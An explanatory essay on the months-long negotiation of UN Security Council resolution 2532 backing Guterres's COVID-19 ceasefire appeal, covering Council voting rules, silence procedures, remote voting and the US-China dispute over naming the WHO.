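# The Security Council's delayed COVID-19 resolution 2532 and what it implies for an AI emergency

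## What was the Security Council asked to do about COVID-19?

On 23 March 2020, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on warring parties everywhere to stop fighting at once so that the world could deal with COVID-19. The United Nations Security Council unanimously backed his call in resolution 2532, but only on 1 July, 100 days later. The delay was mainly because the United States and China could not agree on whether the text might name the World Health Organization (WHO). It also bears on whether the Council could act in time in an AI emergency, meaning a fast-moving, cross-border harm that AI systems cause or enable and that governments must answer within hours or days.

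### The Council and its votes

The UN's founding treaty, the Charter, gives the Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security". Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, made up of all UN member states, elects the other ten for two-year terms. In mid-2020 the elected members were Belgium, the Dominican Republic, Estonia, Germany, Indonesia, Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, South Africa, Tunisia and Viet Nam.

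Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, which sets the Council apart from other UN bodies. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide from an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, groups the Council's main powers by chapter of the Charter. Under Chapter VI, the Council mostly recommends ways to settle a dispute peacefully. Under Chapter VII, once it has found a threat to the peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Even in a Chapter VII resolution, not every sentence is an order, and whether a sentence is one depends a good deal on its verb.

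A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and on anything other than procedure, any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting "no". A permanent member that dislikes a draft but doesn't want to block it can abstain, as the United Nations' *Voting System* notes, and the draft still passes if nine other members vote for it. A permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the draft has the nine votes it needs. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, on the companion site to the reference book *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, gives an example in which the United States voted against a draft that was failing anyway. Seven elected members acting together can also block a draft by not voting for it.

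No member vetoed the COVID-19 resolution, which didn't reach a vote until all five permanent members could accept it. The veto often works this way in practice, because drafters know which objections could lead to a veto and negotiate around them beforehand.

### How a draft becomes a resolution

The penholder is the Council member that writes a draft and leads negotiations on it. Any member may take the role, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States are the penholders on most subjects, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026). France and Tunisia were the penholders on COVID-19, having merged their separate drafts.

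The Council has no official template for negotiations, but they usually follow the same sequence. The penholder consults the other permanent members, and increasingly some of the elected ones, before anyone else sees a text. It then emails a first version, the "zero draft", to all fifteen members. Diplomats go through the draft line by line, often at the penholder's mission, and check with their capitals for instructions. The United Nations' *How does a Security Council resolution get adopted?* adds that some comments arrive by WhatsApp and that a single word can delay the talks. In the negotiations on Gaza in late 2023, for instance, delegations argued over whether to write "ceasefire" or "cessation of hostilities".

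When the penholder thinks the text is close to agreement, it opens a silence procedure. It sets a deadline, and if no member objects by then, the draft counts as agreed. A member that objects "breaks silence", and the penholder usually returns to private talks with that member.

Breaking silence differs from a veto in that any of the fifteen Council members can do it, including elected ones, and the objection has no legal force. The penholder can still call a vote, but will normally hold off if the objector is a permanent member, because the vote may well fail. The Council used silence only to test whether a draft was ready, whereas the General Assembly used it in spring 2020 to adopt texts. The Assembly had no technical means of voting remotely, so its president could declare a text adopted if nobody objected in time, according to IISD's *UN Bodies Formalize Silence Procedure for Decision-making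 During Pandemic*. A single objection was enough to send a draft back for more talks.

The final draft of a resolution goes out in blue text and is said to be "in blue". A vote usually follows within 24 hours.

A routine text, such as one that renews a peacekeeping mission's mandate, takes roughly two to three weeks from zero draft to vote, according to Security Council Report. The old mandate expires on a known date, and the mission loses its legal basis if members haven't agreed by then, so they either settle or pass a short extension. An endorsement of a ceasefire appeal has no such deadline, so members could keep putting it off without reaching a date on which they had officially failed.

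### Voting without a chamber

The pandemic also stopped the Council from meeting in its usual room. Members last met there on 12 March 2020, and the UN partly closed its New York headquarters on 16 March. For almost two weeks the Council appeared inactive to outsiders, but its diplomats were running some ten test sessions by video and arguing over whether a video meeting could count as a meeting.

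Russia first insisted that members keep meeting in the chamber, which most of them thought unsafe for themselves and for UN staff. It also opposed giving video meetings official status, citing both legal objections and practical ones, such as the difficulty of interpreting into six languages at once. The legal objections were not obviously strong, since the Charter lets the Council meet away from headquarters, and the Council had done so in Addis Ababa, Panama City, Geneva and Nairobi. Security Council Report's *New Security Council Working Methods in the midst of COVID-19* (2020) examined whether the other members could have outvoted Russia. If the question was procedural, nine votes would be enough and no veto would apply. But Russia could have disputed that it was procedural, and a vote to settle that dispute could be vetoed. Members chose to seek consensus.

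On 27 March, a letter from China, which held the Council's rotating monthly presidency, set out a procedure for voting remotely. Video meetings would stay informal, and members would vote on resolutions in writing. Once a draft was final and ready for a vote, the president would circulate it and ask for votes. Each member then had 24 hours to send its vote by letter to the UN Secretariat, and a member that sent nothing counted as absent. The president would circulate the tally within three hours of the deadline and announce the result by video within twelve. The procedure took 36 hours at most, and a resolution passed this way had the same legal status as one adopted in the chamber.

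The Council's arrangements for working remotely worked almost at once. It held its first video meeting, on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, on 24 March, and by the end of the month it had adopted four resolutions in writing, as Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2020) recounts. Three renewed mandates and one dealt with the safety of peacekeepers.

So the Council spent nearly all of the 100-day wait for a COVID-19 resolution agreeing on the text, and the closed building does not explain the delay. Working from home may have made the bargaining more awkward, but from the last days of March the Council could adopt an agreed text in a day and a half. France and Tunisia put their draft in blue on the night of Sunday 28 June, and voting opened at 11 a.m. on 30 June, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19*. The next day Christoph Heusgen, the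 German ambassador who had just taken over as president, reported in *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (Heusgen, 2020) that all fifteen members had sent letters voting in favour.

### The health agency

The WHO is a specialised agency of the UN, part of the UN system but with its own member states, budget and head. It advises governments on health and coordinates their response to outbreaks. The International Health Regulations, the 2005 rules on the cross-border spread of disease, allow its Director-General to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and issue temporary recommendations to governments. According to the lawyer Stefania Negri's *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532*, the Director-General declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020 and characterised the outbreak as a pandemic on 11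 March, when it had reached 114 countries.

The WHO has no power over armed conflict, so it cannot order a ceasefire, send peacekeepers or impose sanctions. The Security Council has authority over wars but no medical expertise.

The Security Council had responded to diseases before COVID-19. In 2000 it adopted a resolution on HIV/AIDS that addressed the health of peacekeepers. In 2014 it went further and found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. In 2018 it called on armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to stop fighting while responders dealt with Ebola there. The new element in 2020, as Negri points out, was the request that fighters stand down worldwide.

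### What Guterres wanted

By 23 March the virus had reached more than 180 countries. In a short statement at an online press conference that day, Guterres called on warring parties to "silence the guns; stop the artillery; end the airstrikes." He argued that health systems in countries at war had collapsed, that the few remaining health workers had often been targeted, and that refugees and displaced people were doubly vulnerable. A ceasefire, he said, would help open corridors for aid and create an opportunity for diplomacy. He set no end date for the ceasefire and proposed no monitors or penalties.

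Journalists questioned whether warring parties would heed the appeal. According to the United Nations' *Transcript of UN Secretary-General's Virtual Press Encounter* (2020), Al Jazeera's reporter raised Libya, where the parties were already supposed to be observing a humanitarian pause and General Khalifa Haftar's side seemed to have used it to step up its campaign. Guterres conceded that the truce there was "not holding very well". He said a global appeal might succeed where local ones had not, because his envoys would work to get "all countries around the world" to put pressure on the parties. When the Russian news agency TASS asked whether any side had committed itself yet, he reported no commitments and said he was only just launching the appeal.

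His plan thus depended on other governments putting pressure on the combatants. A Secretary-General can appeal to an army but can't give it orders, whereas the Council can make demands on behalf of all UN members and can use sanctions and peacekeeping missions in many of the wars concerned. Its permanent members also have their own influence. In 2020 Russia was fighting alongside the Syrian government, and the United States was a major arms supplier to Saudi Arabia, which led one side in the war in Yemen. If the five had agreed on a position, their partners would have known that no patron would protect them from the pressure.

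Guterres made his case to the Council on 9 April, in a closed video session that was its first meeting on the pandemic. He told members that COVID-19 was "first and foremost a health crisis" but that it also endangered peace in eight ways. Governments could lose their citizens' trust, and fragile economies could buckle. Postponed elections might set off political crises. Some fighters would see a chance to escalate while attention was elsewhere, and terrorist groups might too. The pandemic was also showing would-be bioterrorists how unprepared the world was. Peace talks had stalled because mediators couldn't travel, and human rights abuses were growing. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's remarks to the UN Security Council on the COVID-19 pandemic* also includes his request for safe and timely movement of aid goods and staff, which in a war zone depends on the consent of whoever controls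 the roads.

His request to the Council was modest next to that list. He said a "signal of unity and resolve" from its members "would count for a lot", Rappler reported that day. He didn't ask them to manage the outbreak. He had taken the health and economic issues to others. On the day of the ceasefire appeal, he wrote to the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, to urge a coordinated effort to suppress the disease and a large rescue package. He also announced that a $2 billion humanitarian appeal would follow later that week. He had addressed who should lead on health in a statement on 8 April. Its heading, which the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *World Faces Gravest Test since Founding of United Nations* (2020) reproduces, called the WHO "absolutely critical" to the global fight.

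The International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, was cautious even in April 2020 about how much the Council's support could achieve. The Parliament of Australia's *UN call for global ceasefires amidst COVID-19* quotes its argument that the motives behind most wars are particular and often very local, and that "no universal appeal, however powerful, can erase them". Someone would still have to negotiate each ceasefire separately, while mediators were stuck at home. That seems right, and it limits what anyone should have expected from a resolution. But it is compatible with Guterres's view, since he was asking for extra pressure behind those separate negotiations. Such pressure helps most while the parties are still deciding how to respond.

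The Security Council was asked to give political backing to a ceasefire, which it could have done without ruling on anybody's handling of the virus. The draft that France and Tunisia put forward in early May mentioned health agencies in a paragraph about supporting all countries and the relevant parts of the UN system. That reference was disputed, but the call to stop fighting did not depend on it.

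## How did the talks run from March to July 2020?

On 18 March, before Guterres made his appeal, Estonia, an elected member of the Council, proposed a press statement on COVID-19. Press statements are short agreed texts that place no legal duties on anyone. China and South Africa questioned what the pandemic had to do with international peace and security. Security Council Report recounts that they also doubted whether passages on subjects such as the global economy fell within the Council's mandate. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, publicly described the virus that month as a public health matter outside the Council's "geopolitical" remit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

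The objection had some merit, because the Council's earlier resolutions on disease had concerned peacekeepers or outbreaks in particular regions, and the world economy is outside its remit. Guterres's appeal on 23 March made the objection much weaker, because he asked for fighting to stop, which is plainly a matter for the Council.

IPS's *US Pulls the Plug on a UN Global Cease-Fire Resolution*, an article by the UN news site PassBlue, describes Estonia's attempt differently. It cites a single unnamed diplomat, who said that Estonia submitted a draft resolution in early March and that China led the opposition because the draft referred to human rights. Security Council Report gives an exact date and describes a different kind of text, so its version is safer to rely on, though both may describe the same episode.

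Estonia soon set its statement aside, because the United States and China were already arguing over a different text.

### Two drafts at once

Around the time of Estonia's proposal, French president Emmanuel Macron opened high-level talks among the five permanent members. He wanted a resolution calling for an immediate worldwide halt to fighting and a summit where the five leaders would agree on a common approach to the pandemic. The talks soon stalled over what to call the virus, where it came from and how to describe governments' early responses.

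The United States wanted the text to link the virus explicitly to China. According to IPS, the Trump administration demanded the name "Wuhan virus", after the city where doctors first found it. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Washington also wanted any resolution to record the Chinese origins of the 2003 SARS epidemic. In Fox News' *Coronavirus crisis sparks new tensions between US and China*, a State Department official defended the demand, arguing that China's mishandling of the outbreak was itself a threat to international peace and security. Bloomberg's *U.S. Bid to Single Out China at UN Stalls Amid Wider Effort* reported that the American effort had stalled by 27 March. China held the Security Council's presidency that month and, in the Council on Foreign Relations' view, was delaying any text at all.

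With the permanent members deadlocked, Tunisia circulated its own draft to the other nine elected members at the end of March. The draft endorsed the ceasefire appeal. The elected members disagreed over sanctions but not over the name of the virus.

South Africa wanted the Council to call for lifting or waiving economic measures that could hamper a country's response to the pandemic. Guterres had suggested such waivers to the G20 on 26 March, and the African Union and the Southern African Development Community had made similar calls. Several elected members agreed with South Africa. The European elected members replied that permanent members, above all the United States, would never accept the proposal. They were also concerned that the language might affect the European Union's sanctions, which they said already contained humanitarian exemptions.

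Experts from the ten elected members' missions negotiated on 6 and 8 April. On the evening of 8 April, Tunisia put the text under a silence procedure among the ten to test privately whether they could present a common draft. The procedure did not commit the permanent members to anything.

The next day Guterres briefed the Council. All the elected members except South Africa had asked for the meeting a week earlier, but some permanent members had been uneasy about holding it while efforts to calm the dispute between Washington and Beijing continued. Security Council Report's *Informal Council Meeting on the COVID-19 Pandemic via Videoconferencing* (2020) suggests that members chose a closed format partly to seek a common position. In an open meeting they could have submitted statements for publication, which would have given the United States and China another place to attack each other.

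The meeting produced only "press elements", a few agreed lines for journalists. IPS calls these the weakest formal response the Council can make in public. Members expressed support for "all efforts of the Secretary-General" on the pandemic's effects in conflict-affected countries and recalled the need for unity. The wording was broad enough to cover the ceasefire appeal but did not mention it.

Shortly after the meeting, South Africa broke silence on the Tunisian draft, meaning it formally objected, because of the sanctions issue. Belgium and Germany then agreed to add sanctions language because they expected the permanent members to strike it out later and did not want to delay the ten elected members any longer. Estonia still objected, so the drafters put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around a paragraph encouraging countries to ease economic measures and another on granting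 humanitarian exemptions under existing sanctions. After about two weeks of work, the elected members still had not settled the most disputed part of the text.

By this point, China and the United States had agreed to call the virus COVID-19. Russia and the United States had both worried that a demand for a general ceasefire might cover their military operations against terrorist groups. France had added an exemption for counter-terrorism operations, so both countries could accept a Council endorsement of the ceasefire.

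In mid-April, Macron said that Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Boris Johnson had each told him they agreed to back Guterres's call, and that he expected Vladimir Putin to agree too. The five leaders would then endorse it together by video. KSL's *France urging top powers to endorse UN virus cease-fire call* also quotes Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, who would say only "we do not rule it out". The leaders' approval of the idea did not settle the text, and by then a new dispute had begun.

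### The WHO becomes the sticking point

On 14 April Trump announced that the United States would halt its funding of the WHO while it reviewed the agency's handling of the pandemic. According to Security Council Report, the American objections to naming the agency began with that announcement. Some press accounts from May suggest that the dispute began earlier. *US Objects to UN Resolution on Coronavirus in Dispute With China*, an Associated Press story published by NBC New York, reports that the United States and China had disagreed over the WHO for almost seven weeks, which would put the start of the dispute in late March.

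The later date fits better with the negotiations in March, when the United States was pressing for a reference to the virus's Chinese origin. If that date is right, the United States and China argued over one subject for about three weeks, reached a compromise, and then began to disagree about another.

China wanted any resolution to include the WHO's role in tackling the pandemic. France and Tunisia, which were by then merging their drafts, postponed the issue. On 21 April they circulated a version with a note that negotiators would decide the wording on the WHO at the end, IPS reports.

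The two countries presented the merged draft to the whole Council as co-penholders on 23 April. Security Council Report's *May 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) records that they did so in a closed video meeting under "any other business", a slot for matters not on the formal agenda. The draft endorsed the ceasefire appeal and called for countries to coordinate their response to the virus.

Four days later, France and Tunisia circulated a revised draft. They had apparently incorporated every comment from members that did not directly contradict another. They extended the humanitarian pause from 30 consecutive days to 90 because some members thought a month was too short to deliver the aid that countries at war would need. They also added a passage acknowledging the role of women in the response to COVID-19.

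The United States then offered to withdraw all its other proposed changes if the text left out the WHO. Those changes included language on the need for greater "transparency", which China opposed because Washington apparently meant China's conduct during the outbreak. Some members thought the ceasefire mattered most and tried to persuade China to take the deal. One diplomat said it was up to China to decide, according to AFP's *US withdraws support for UN Security Council global ceasefire resolution* (2020).

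China did not accept it at the time. According to AFP, Washington threatened to veto any text that named the WHO, and Beijing any text that did not. The Reuters correspondent Nichols (2020), in *China 'shocked' by U.S. reversal on U.N. coronavirus action*, reports only that both had "raised the prospect" of a veto. Either way, the penholders could not pass a resolution just by finding nine votes for one side. They needed wording that China could read as a reference to the WHO and the United States could read as something else.

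Members met again on 5 May to discuss the draft. France said it had a revised draft ready but would hold it back while it tried to bring China and the United States together. Russia, Indonesia, Niger, South Africa, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Viet Nam all spoke in favour of naming the WHO, and worried that leaving it out would send a negative signal. With China, that made seven of the fifteen members, and Nichols reports that some of the others considered the mention a marginal issue. A few days later an unnamed Chinese diplomat claimed, in Xinhua's *US responsible for Security Council impasse over resolution on COVID-19* (2020), that every member but one favoured supporting the agency. Perhaps they all did in principle, but several of them had just been urging China to drop the mention.

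### The silence procedure of 7 May

On Thursday 7 May, France and Tunisia replaced the WHO's name with a general phrase. The new paragraph emphasised the need to support all countries and "all relevant entities of the United Nations system, including specialized health agencies". The plural "agencies" disguised a reference to the WHO, which is the UN system's only specialized health agency.

They handled transparency in a similar way. The draft welcomed the measures Guterres had proposed in response to the pandemic's effects on countries in conflict, but did not use the word "transparency". Guterres had called for transparency, so each of the two powers could find an indirect reference to what it wanted. The penholders put the text under silence until 2 p.m. New York time on Friday.

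Around noon on Friday 8 May the United States broke silence. Its delegation told the other fourteen members that it "cannot support the current draft" and gave no further detail. Russia also asked for more time. IPS reports that one diplomat thought Russia had woken up late and wanted to insert itself into the process. World Politics Review's *Is All Hope Lost for a Global Cease-Fire Resolution at the U.N.?* describes the other fourteen as ready to back the text. That fairly identifies the United States as the obstacle, but Russia may have wanted changes too.

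While the objection was circulating, Estonia, the Council's president for May, was hosting a video conference on the 75th anniversary of the end of the Second World War in Europe. More than 50 ministers took part, and most appealed for multilateralism.

The United States stopped the procedure that would have led to a vote on this draft, as DW's *US blocks UN vote on coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reports. Several outlets mistakenly called this a veto, although the Council never voted on the draft. The Morning Star, a British newspaper, wrote that the United States "used its veto", and Telesur's *US Blocks Vote on UN’s Bid for Global Ceasefire Amid COVID-19* (2020) wrote of a "US veto".

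France and Tunisia, the penholders, could still have called a vote. The United States would then have had to choose in public between accepting the phrase about health agencies and vetoing a ceasefire that it claimed to support. Instead, France and Tunisia went back to private talks, which kept the draft under consideration but also spared the United States that choice.

### Had Washington agreed?

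According to most accounts from the time, the United States changed its mind overnight. Negotiators told AFP that the United States had agreed to the text on Thursday. Diplomats told the Associated Press the same, although its story also uses the word "reportedly". Several diplomats told PassBlue, in the IPS article, that senior American officials had shown signs of supporting the text on Thursday night. Security Council Report writes that France and Tunisia had started the silence procedure on the understanding that the United States was "amenable".

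The strongest criticism came from China, whose diplomat told Nichols that the United States "had agreed to the compromise text" and called the reversal "shocking and regretful". An American diplomat denied that there had been any agreement and said the US mission had sent the text to Washington for review on Thursday.

The number of reports contradicting the American denial does not prove it false. All the diplomats spoke anonymously, and since only fifteen delegations were in the talks, several reporters may have heard from the same few people. Much of the evidence also fits the American account. A mission in New York can tell a penholder that a compromise looks promising and then learn that its superiors dislike it. The Associated Press reports that senior US officials objected, as one would expect if Washington had overruled its diplomats. The IPS report is some evidence against this explanation,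 since the diplomats it cites attributed Thursday's encouraging signs to senior officials as well.

France and Tunisia probably had a favourable signal from the American side but not its final approval. If so, China's claim, reported by Xinhua, that the United States "reneged" was too strong. A silence procedure exists partly to let governments review a text one last time, and an objection before the deadline is legitimate. But the American denial does not explain why so many diplomats were surprised, as CNN (2020) reported. Experienced negotiators had treated the signal as good enough to act on.

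It was also somewhat unclear what the United States wanted. Most diplomats blamed the phrase about health agencies, which Nichols says Washington rejected as an obvious reference to the WHO. Other sources told AFP that Washington wanted to go back to an earlier draft that stressed transparency.

The State Department's public answer was consistent with both explanations. It said the Council should adopt either a resolution limited to the ceasefire or a broader one that fully dealt with transparency and accountability. The second option revived the transparency demand, which the United States had offered to drop in April. A Council diplomat told CNN, "We are back to square one". The department also accused China of repeatedly blocking compromises and of using the resolution "to advance false narratives" about its response in Wuhan.

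### A shorter draft from Germany and Estonia

On 12 May Germany and Estonia tried the first of those options by circulating a draft that backed Guterres's appeal and called for a 90-day humanitarian truce. According to Inquirer News' *New resolution on pandemic truce presented to UN Security Council* (2020), the draft had five main points, compared with nine in the French and Tunisian text, and left out health agencies and transparency. Heusgen, the German ambassador, argued that support for the ceasefire had to come before every other priority.

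The fifteen ambassadors held closed consultations that day. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said afterwards that members agreed on almost all the rest of the French and Tunisian resolution and were willing to reach a final agreement. Associated Press' *UN council tries again to agree on COVID 19 resolution* (2020) reports that Tunisia's ambassador, Kais Kabtani, promised new compromises "very soon" and said his government was consulting at the highest political level.

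Two days later Kelly Craft, the US ambassador, signalled that she would accept the short draft. She said she wanted a streamlined resolution about the ceasefire and humanitarian aid, and did not mind which country proposed it. China rejected the short draft. A Chinese diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US, China deadlock over UN coronavirus action deepens* said there was "no possibility for adoption" because the French and Tunisian draft still had overwhelming support and was the best way forward.

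Within a week, China and the United States had each rejected a ceasefire text that the other would accept, which complicates the view that the United States alone held up the resolution. China had moved further by then, dropping its demand that the text name the WHO, and the United States had blocked the text that was closest to agreement. But China could have had a ceasefire resolution in mid-May if it had accepted a text without even an indirect reference to the WHO and at least nine members had voted for it. Nobody tested whether nine would, and according to Security Council Report the short draft never gained traction.

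The draft also divided the Europeans. Germany and Estonia had not coordinated it with France, and Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group said "the French are not happy" in Inquirer News' *Europe at odds as US, China fight over pandemic at UN* (2020). Some of the tension predated the draft, because France had chosen to concentrate on the other permanent members while its European partners sat among the ten elected members. Estonia was due to hold the Council presidency in May, France in June and Germany in July. The three countries had called a joint press conference to celebrate this "European Spring", but abruptly cancelled it.

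Some diplomats suspected that the United States had inspired the new text, though the evidence was thin. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had called Estonia's foreign minister the day it came out, and one anonymous diplomat said that "everybody knows who is behind the new draft". Gowan said that Germany and Estonia were trying to clean up a mess the United States had made. He added that Estonia put its security ties with Washington first and that Germany hoped to show leadership on the pandemic, so both had their own reasons to want a text the Americans could support.

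The penholders told members at another closed meeting on 21 May that they would keep trying to broker an agreement. The talks then made very little progress for some weeks. Around the end of May, Trump announced that the United States would permanently end its relationship with the WHO, which made the Americans even less likely to concede on naming the WHO in the resolution.

### The June compromise

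In June, when France held the Council presidency, the penholders, France and Tunisia, tried to refer to the WHO indirectly. They proposed that the Council record that it had "considered" General Assembly resolution 74/270, adopted on 2 April, which acknowledges the WHO's crucial role in the response to COVID-19. The Council's own resolution would not have named the WHO or mentioned health agencies, so readers would have found the reference only by looking up the Assembly's text.

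The other members supported the idea. The United States approved it, and China then accepted it. The Conversation's *Coronavirus*, an academic overview from July 2020, calls the wording "even more opaque" than the May version.

The table lists the main wordings that members tried. The first comes from the March dispute over the virus's origin, and the others come from the dispute over the WHO and transparency.

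| Wording | Who accepted it | Who refused it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that the virus came from China (March) | The United States, which proposed it | China | By mid-April both had agreed to call the virus COVID-19 |
| The WHO named (April to early May) | China, which insisted on it; Russia, Indonesia, Niger, South Africa, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Viet Nam spoke for it on 5 May | The United States | The penholders took the name out on 7 May |
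| Language on "transparency" (April, and again from 8 May) | The United States, which proposed it | China | The United States offered to drop it in late April, then revived it as one of two options |
| "Specialized health agencies" (7 May) | China and most other members; Russia asked for more time | The United States | The United States broke silence on 8 May |
| Ceasefire only (12 May) | Germany and Estonia, which proposed it; the United States signalled support | China | The draft gained no traction, and nobody put it to a vote |
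| "Considered" resolution 74/270 (June) | All members, including the United States and China | Nobody | It went into the final text |

### The final draft and the vote

France and Tunisia put the draft in blue on Sunday 28 June, this time skipping the silence procedure. The United States had asked for a late change, so the text had the Council only "recognizing", rather than "welcoming", all the efforts and measures that Guterres had proposed on the pandemic's impact in conflict-affected countries.

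The choice between "welcoming" and "recognising" Guterres's proposals mattered because of sanctions. He had suggested to the G20 that governments waive sanctions that weakened a country's response to the virus. The draft never mentioned waivers, but if the Council welcomed all his proposals, it could be understood to welcome that one too. Recognising them would only acknowledge that he had made them. The disagreement that South Africa had raised among the elected members in April had therefore returned in the last days of June.

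Russia objected to the change and said it would submit amendments by the morning of Tuesday 30 June. It submitted none, and voting by letter on the existing text opened that day. Russia voted in favour, so it evidently did not object to the verb strongly enough to veto the resolution or even abstain.

On 1 July the Council announced that it had adopted the resolution by fifteen votes to none. Guterres welcomed the decision and called on countries to "redouble their efforts for peace", according to UN News' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN’s global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020).

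In their statements on the vote, the United States and China kept to the positions they had taken in May. The United States supported the resolution but complained that it lacked crucial language on transparency and data sharing. China said the Council should have responded to Guterres at once, and blamed the delay on an unnamed country that it accused of politicising the talks.

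## Why did the name of one agency hold up the resolution?

Naming the WHO would not have changed the resolution's ceasefire terms for any army or rebel group. At the end of April, a Western ambassador told AFP that the mention was a side issue in a text about a ceasefire, according to Inquirer's *US, China block UN resolution in spat over WHO handling of pandemic* (2020). At that point the draft had a blank space for the reference to the WHO. The United States and China had both accepted the ceasefire but couldn't agree on how to fill the blank.

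The dispute over naming the WHO explains most of the delay in May and June, but not the delay in the first weeks after Guterres's appeal, when members were arguing about other things.

### Where the 100 days went

France and Tunisia presented their merged draft on 23 April, 31 days after the appeal. They put the final draft in blue, ready for a vote, 66 days later, and voting took three more days. Security Council Report dates the start of the American objection to the WHO to 14 April, so the objection can't explain any of the first 22 days of delay.

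| Period in 2020 | Days | What mainly occupied the negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March to 14 April | 22 | The virus's name and origin, sanctions waivers, counter-terrorism operations |
| 14 to 23 April | 9 | Merging the French and Tunisian drafts, with the WHO wording left for later |
| 23 April to 8 May | 15 | The WHO, until the United States broke silence |
| 8 May to 28 June | 51 | The WHO, with the American demand for transparency back in play |
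| 28 June to 1 July | 3 | A late change to the sanctions wording, then the vote |

How long the WHO dispute delayed the resolution depends on when the Council would have voted without it. AFP reported on Thursday 30 April that diplomats had expected a vote that week. A vote that day would have come 38 days after the appeal, so the dispute added about 62 days. That estimate is probably a little high, since expected votes often slip and the sanctions wording could have caused trouble in April as it did in June. Two months is a reasonable round figure, and the other five or six weeks of delay had other causes.

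The Council spent some of that time deciding what it could usefully do about a pandemic. Gowan, in *The UN at Crossroads of COVID-19*, recalls that Tunisia first had in mind a broad resolution, with passages on training medics and developing a vaccine. Most diplomats thought this went too far for a body concerned with security, and one European official warned the Council not to "bite off more than it can chew". Gowan also argues that the Council had few practical tools. In Iran and Italy, which the virus struck early, the UN had hardly any humanitarian or security staff for the Council to use. The ceasefire appeal solved the problem because endorsing it was plainly within the Council's role, but members spent early April reaching that solution.

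Disagreement over sanctions waivers delayed the ten elected members for about two weeks and resurfaced at the very end. Counter-terrorism was easier to settle with France's exemption. The lawyer Pavone writes in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* (2021) that the United States and Russia feared a global ceasefire would hamper their operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Gowan writes that the United Kingdom also would not accept limits on such operations. These disagreements were about what governments would have to do, and drafters could resolve them with an exception or a vaguer verb.

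There is little evidence that remote diplomacy caused much of the delay. International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council’s Coronavirus Response* (2020) mentions "the tedium of months of online meetings" but does not attribute the deadlock to them. The American objection in May apparently came from senior officials in Washington, and ambassadors meeting in person in New York could not have overruled them. Meeting in person might have helped diplomats find the June compromise sooner, but this can't be proved.

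### The American case against the WHO

In the White House Rose Garden on 14 April, Trump accused the WHO of taking China's assurances at face value. He said it had failed to investigate credible reports from Wuhan in December 2019 that the virus was spreading between people, and had then repeated until mid-January that it was not. He also attacked the agency for opposing his restrictions on travel from China. He said American taxpayers gave the WHO $400 million to $500 million a year, while China gave roughly $40 million, so the United States had a duty to insist on accountability. He argued that the world could have contained the outbreak at its source if the WHO had sent experts to China early and exposed the lack of transparency there.

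Trump's criticism of the WHO was only partly fair. Just Security, an American law and policy site, notes that his critics saw an attempt to deflect blame from his own failures, but also that the WHO's conduct and statements "haven't always helped its own cause". But Trump offered no calculation to support his claim that the agency's reliance on Chinese disclosures had probably caused a twentyfold increase in cases worldwide.

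The speech changed what a reference to the WHO would mean. Trump had ordered a 60-to-90-day review of the agency, according to PassBlue's *Trump, Following Up on His Earlier Threat, to Withhold Funding to WHO* (2020). IPS reported that China wanted a clause commending the agency's efforts. If the United States had voted for that clause in late April, it would have praised an organisation that its president had just accused of covering up the spread of the virus.

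Two weeks before the speech, the United States did not object to such praise in General Assembly resolution 74/270, although a single objection could have stopped the resolution on 2 April. Trump first threatened the agency's funding in public on 7 April, Just Security reports, and halted it a week later. This sequence is further evidence that the dispute in the Council began in mid-April.

The quarrel grew worse while the Council was negotiating. In May Trump gave the WHO 30 days to make "major substantive improvements", but he announced the American exit only 11 days later, according to Good Morning America (2020). That was 29 May, 45 days after he ordered a review that was supposed to last at least 60. He made the announcement in a speech about China. The White House's *Remarks on United States Actions Against China* (2020) deal with trade, espionage, Hong Kong and Chinese companies on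 American stock exchanges, and include a few sentences on the WHO. One is "China has total control over the World Health Organization". A president who believed that would have seen a resolution praising the WHO as much like praise for China.

American officials said they supported Guterres's call for a ceasefire, and pointed to nearly $6.5 billion in American public and private contributions to the international response. Pompeo said that was more than twelve times what China had given, CNN reported. The officials could soundly argue that a ceasefire resolution did not need to mention a health agency, but they weakened that argument by continuing to offer a broader alternative text on transparency, which was no more relevant to a ceasefire than the WHO was.

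### The Chinese case for naming it

China's best argument was that the Council had named the WHO in its resolutions on HIV/AIDS and Ebola, so leaving it out of a resolution on a much larger outbreak would have been conspicuous. The diplomat who spoke to Xinhua in May cited the Ebola resolution and said that developing countries, including African states, relied on the agency's help. According to Pavone, the 2014 Ebola resolution, Resolution 2177, recognised the WHO's central role and urged governments to carry out its temporary recommendations. The Obama administration had promoted that resolution in cooperation with China.

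The United States was asking the Council to depart from its past practice. On 5 May, six other members spoke in favour of naming the WHO, and they had no obvious stake in the quarrel between Washington and Beijing.

However, precedent doesn't explain why China held out for so long. SABC News reports that in April Beijing was still arguing that the virus lay outside the Council's mandate. A government could consistently believe that the Council should leave health alone and that, if it didn't, it should defer to the WHO. But China rejected the short draft from Germany and Estonia even though it almost completely met the first concern.

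Gowan thinks China's first priority was to block any criticism of its handling of the outbreak, and that it also saw a chance to embarrass the United States for abandoning the WHO. AFP reported that China responded to the American funding halt by offering the agency more money. A statement of the Chinese position in China Daily listed a $20 million donation and said China "firmly opposes any attempt to weaken the WHO". Each week of American refusal drew attention to that contrast and did Beijing little harm. Gowan is inferring motives, but his account explains China's refusal of the short draft better than precedent does.

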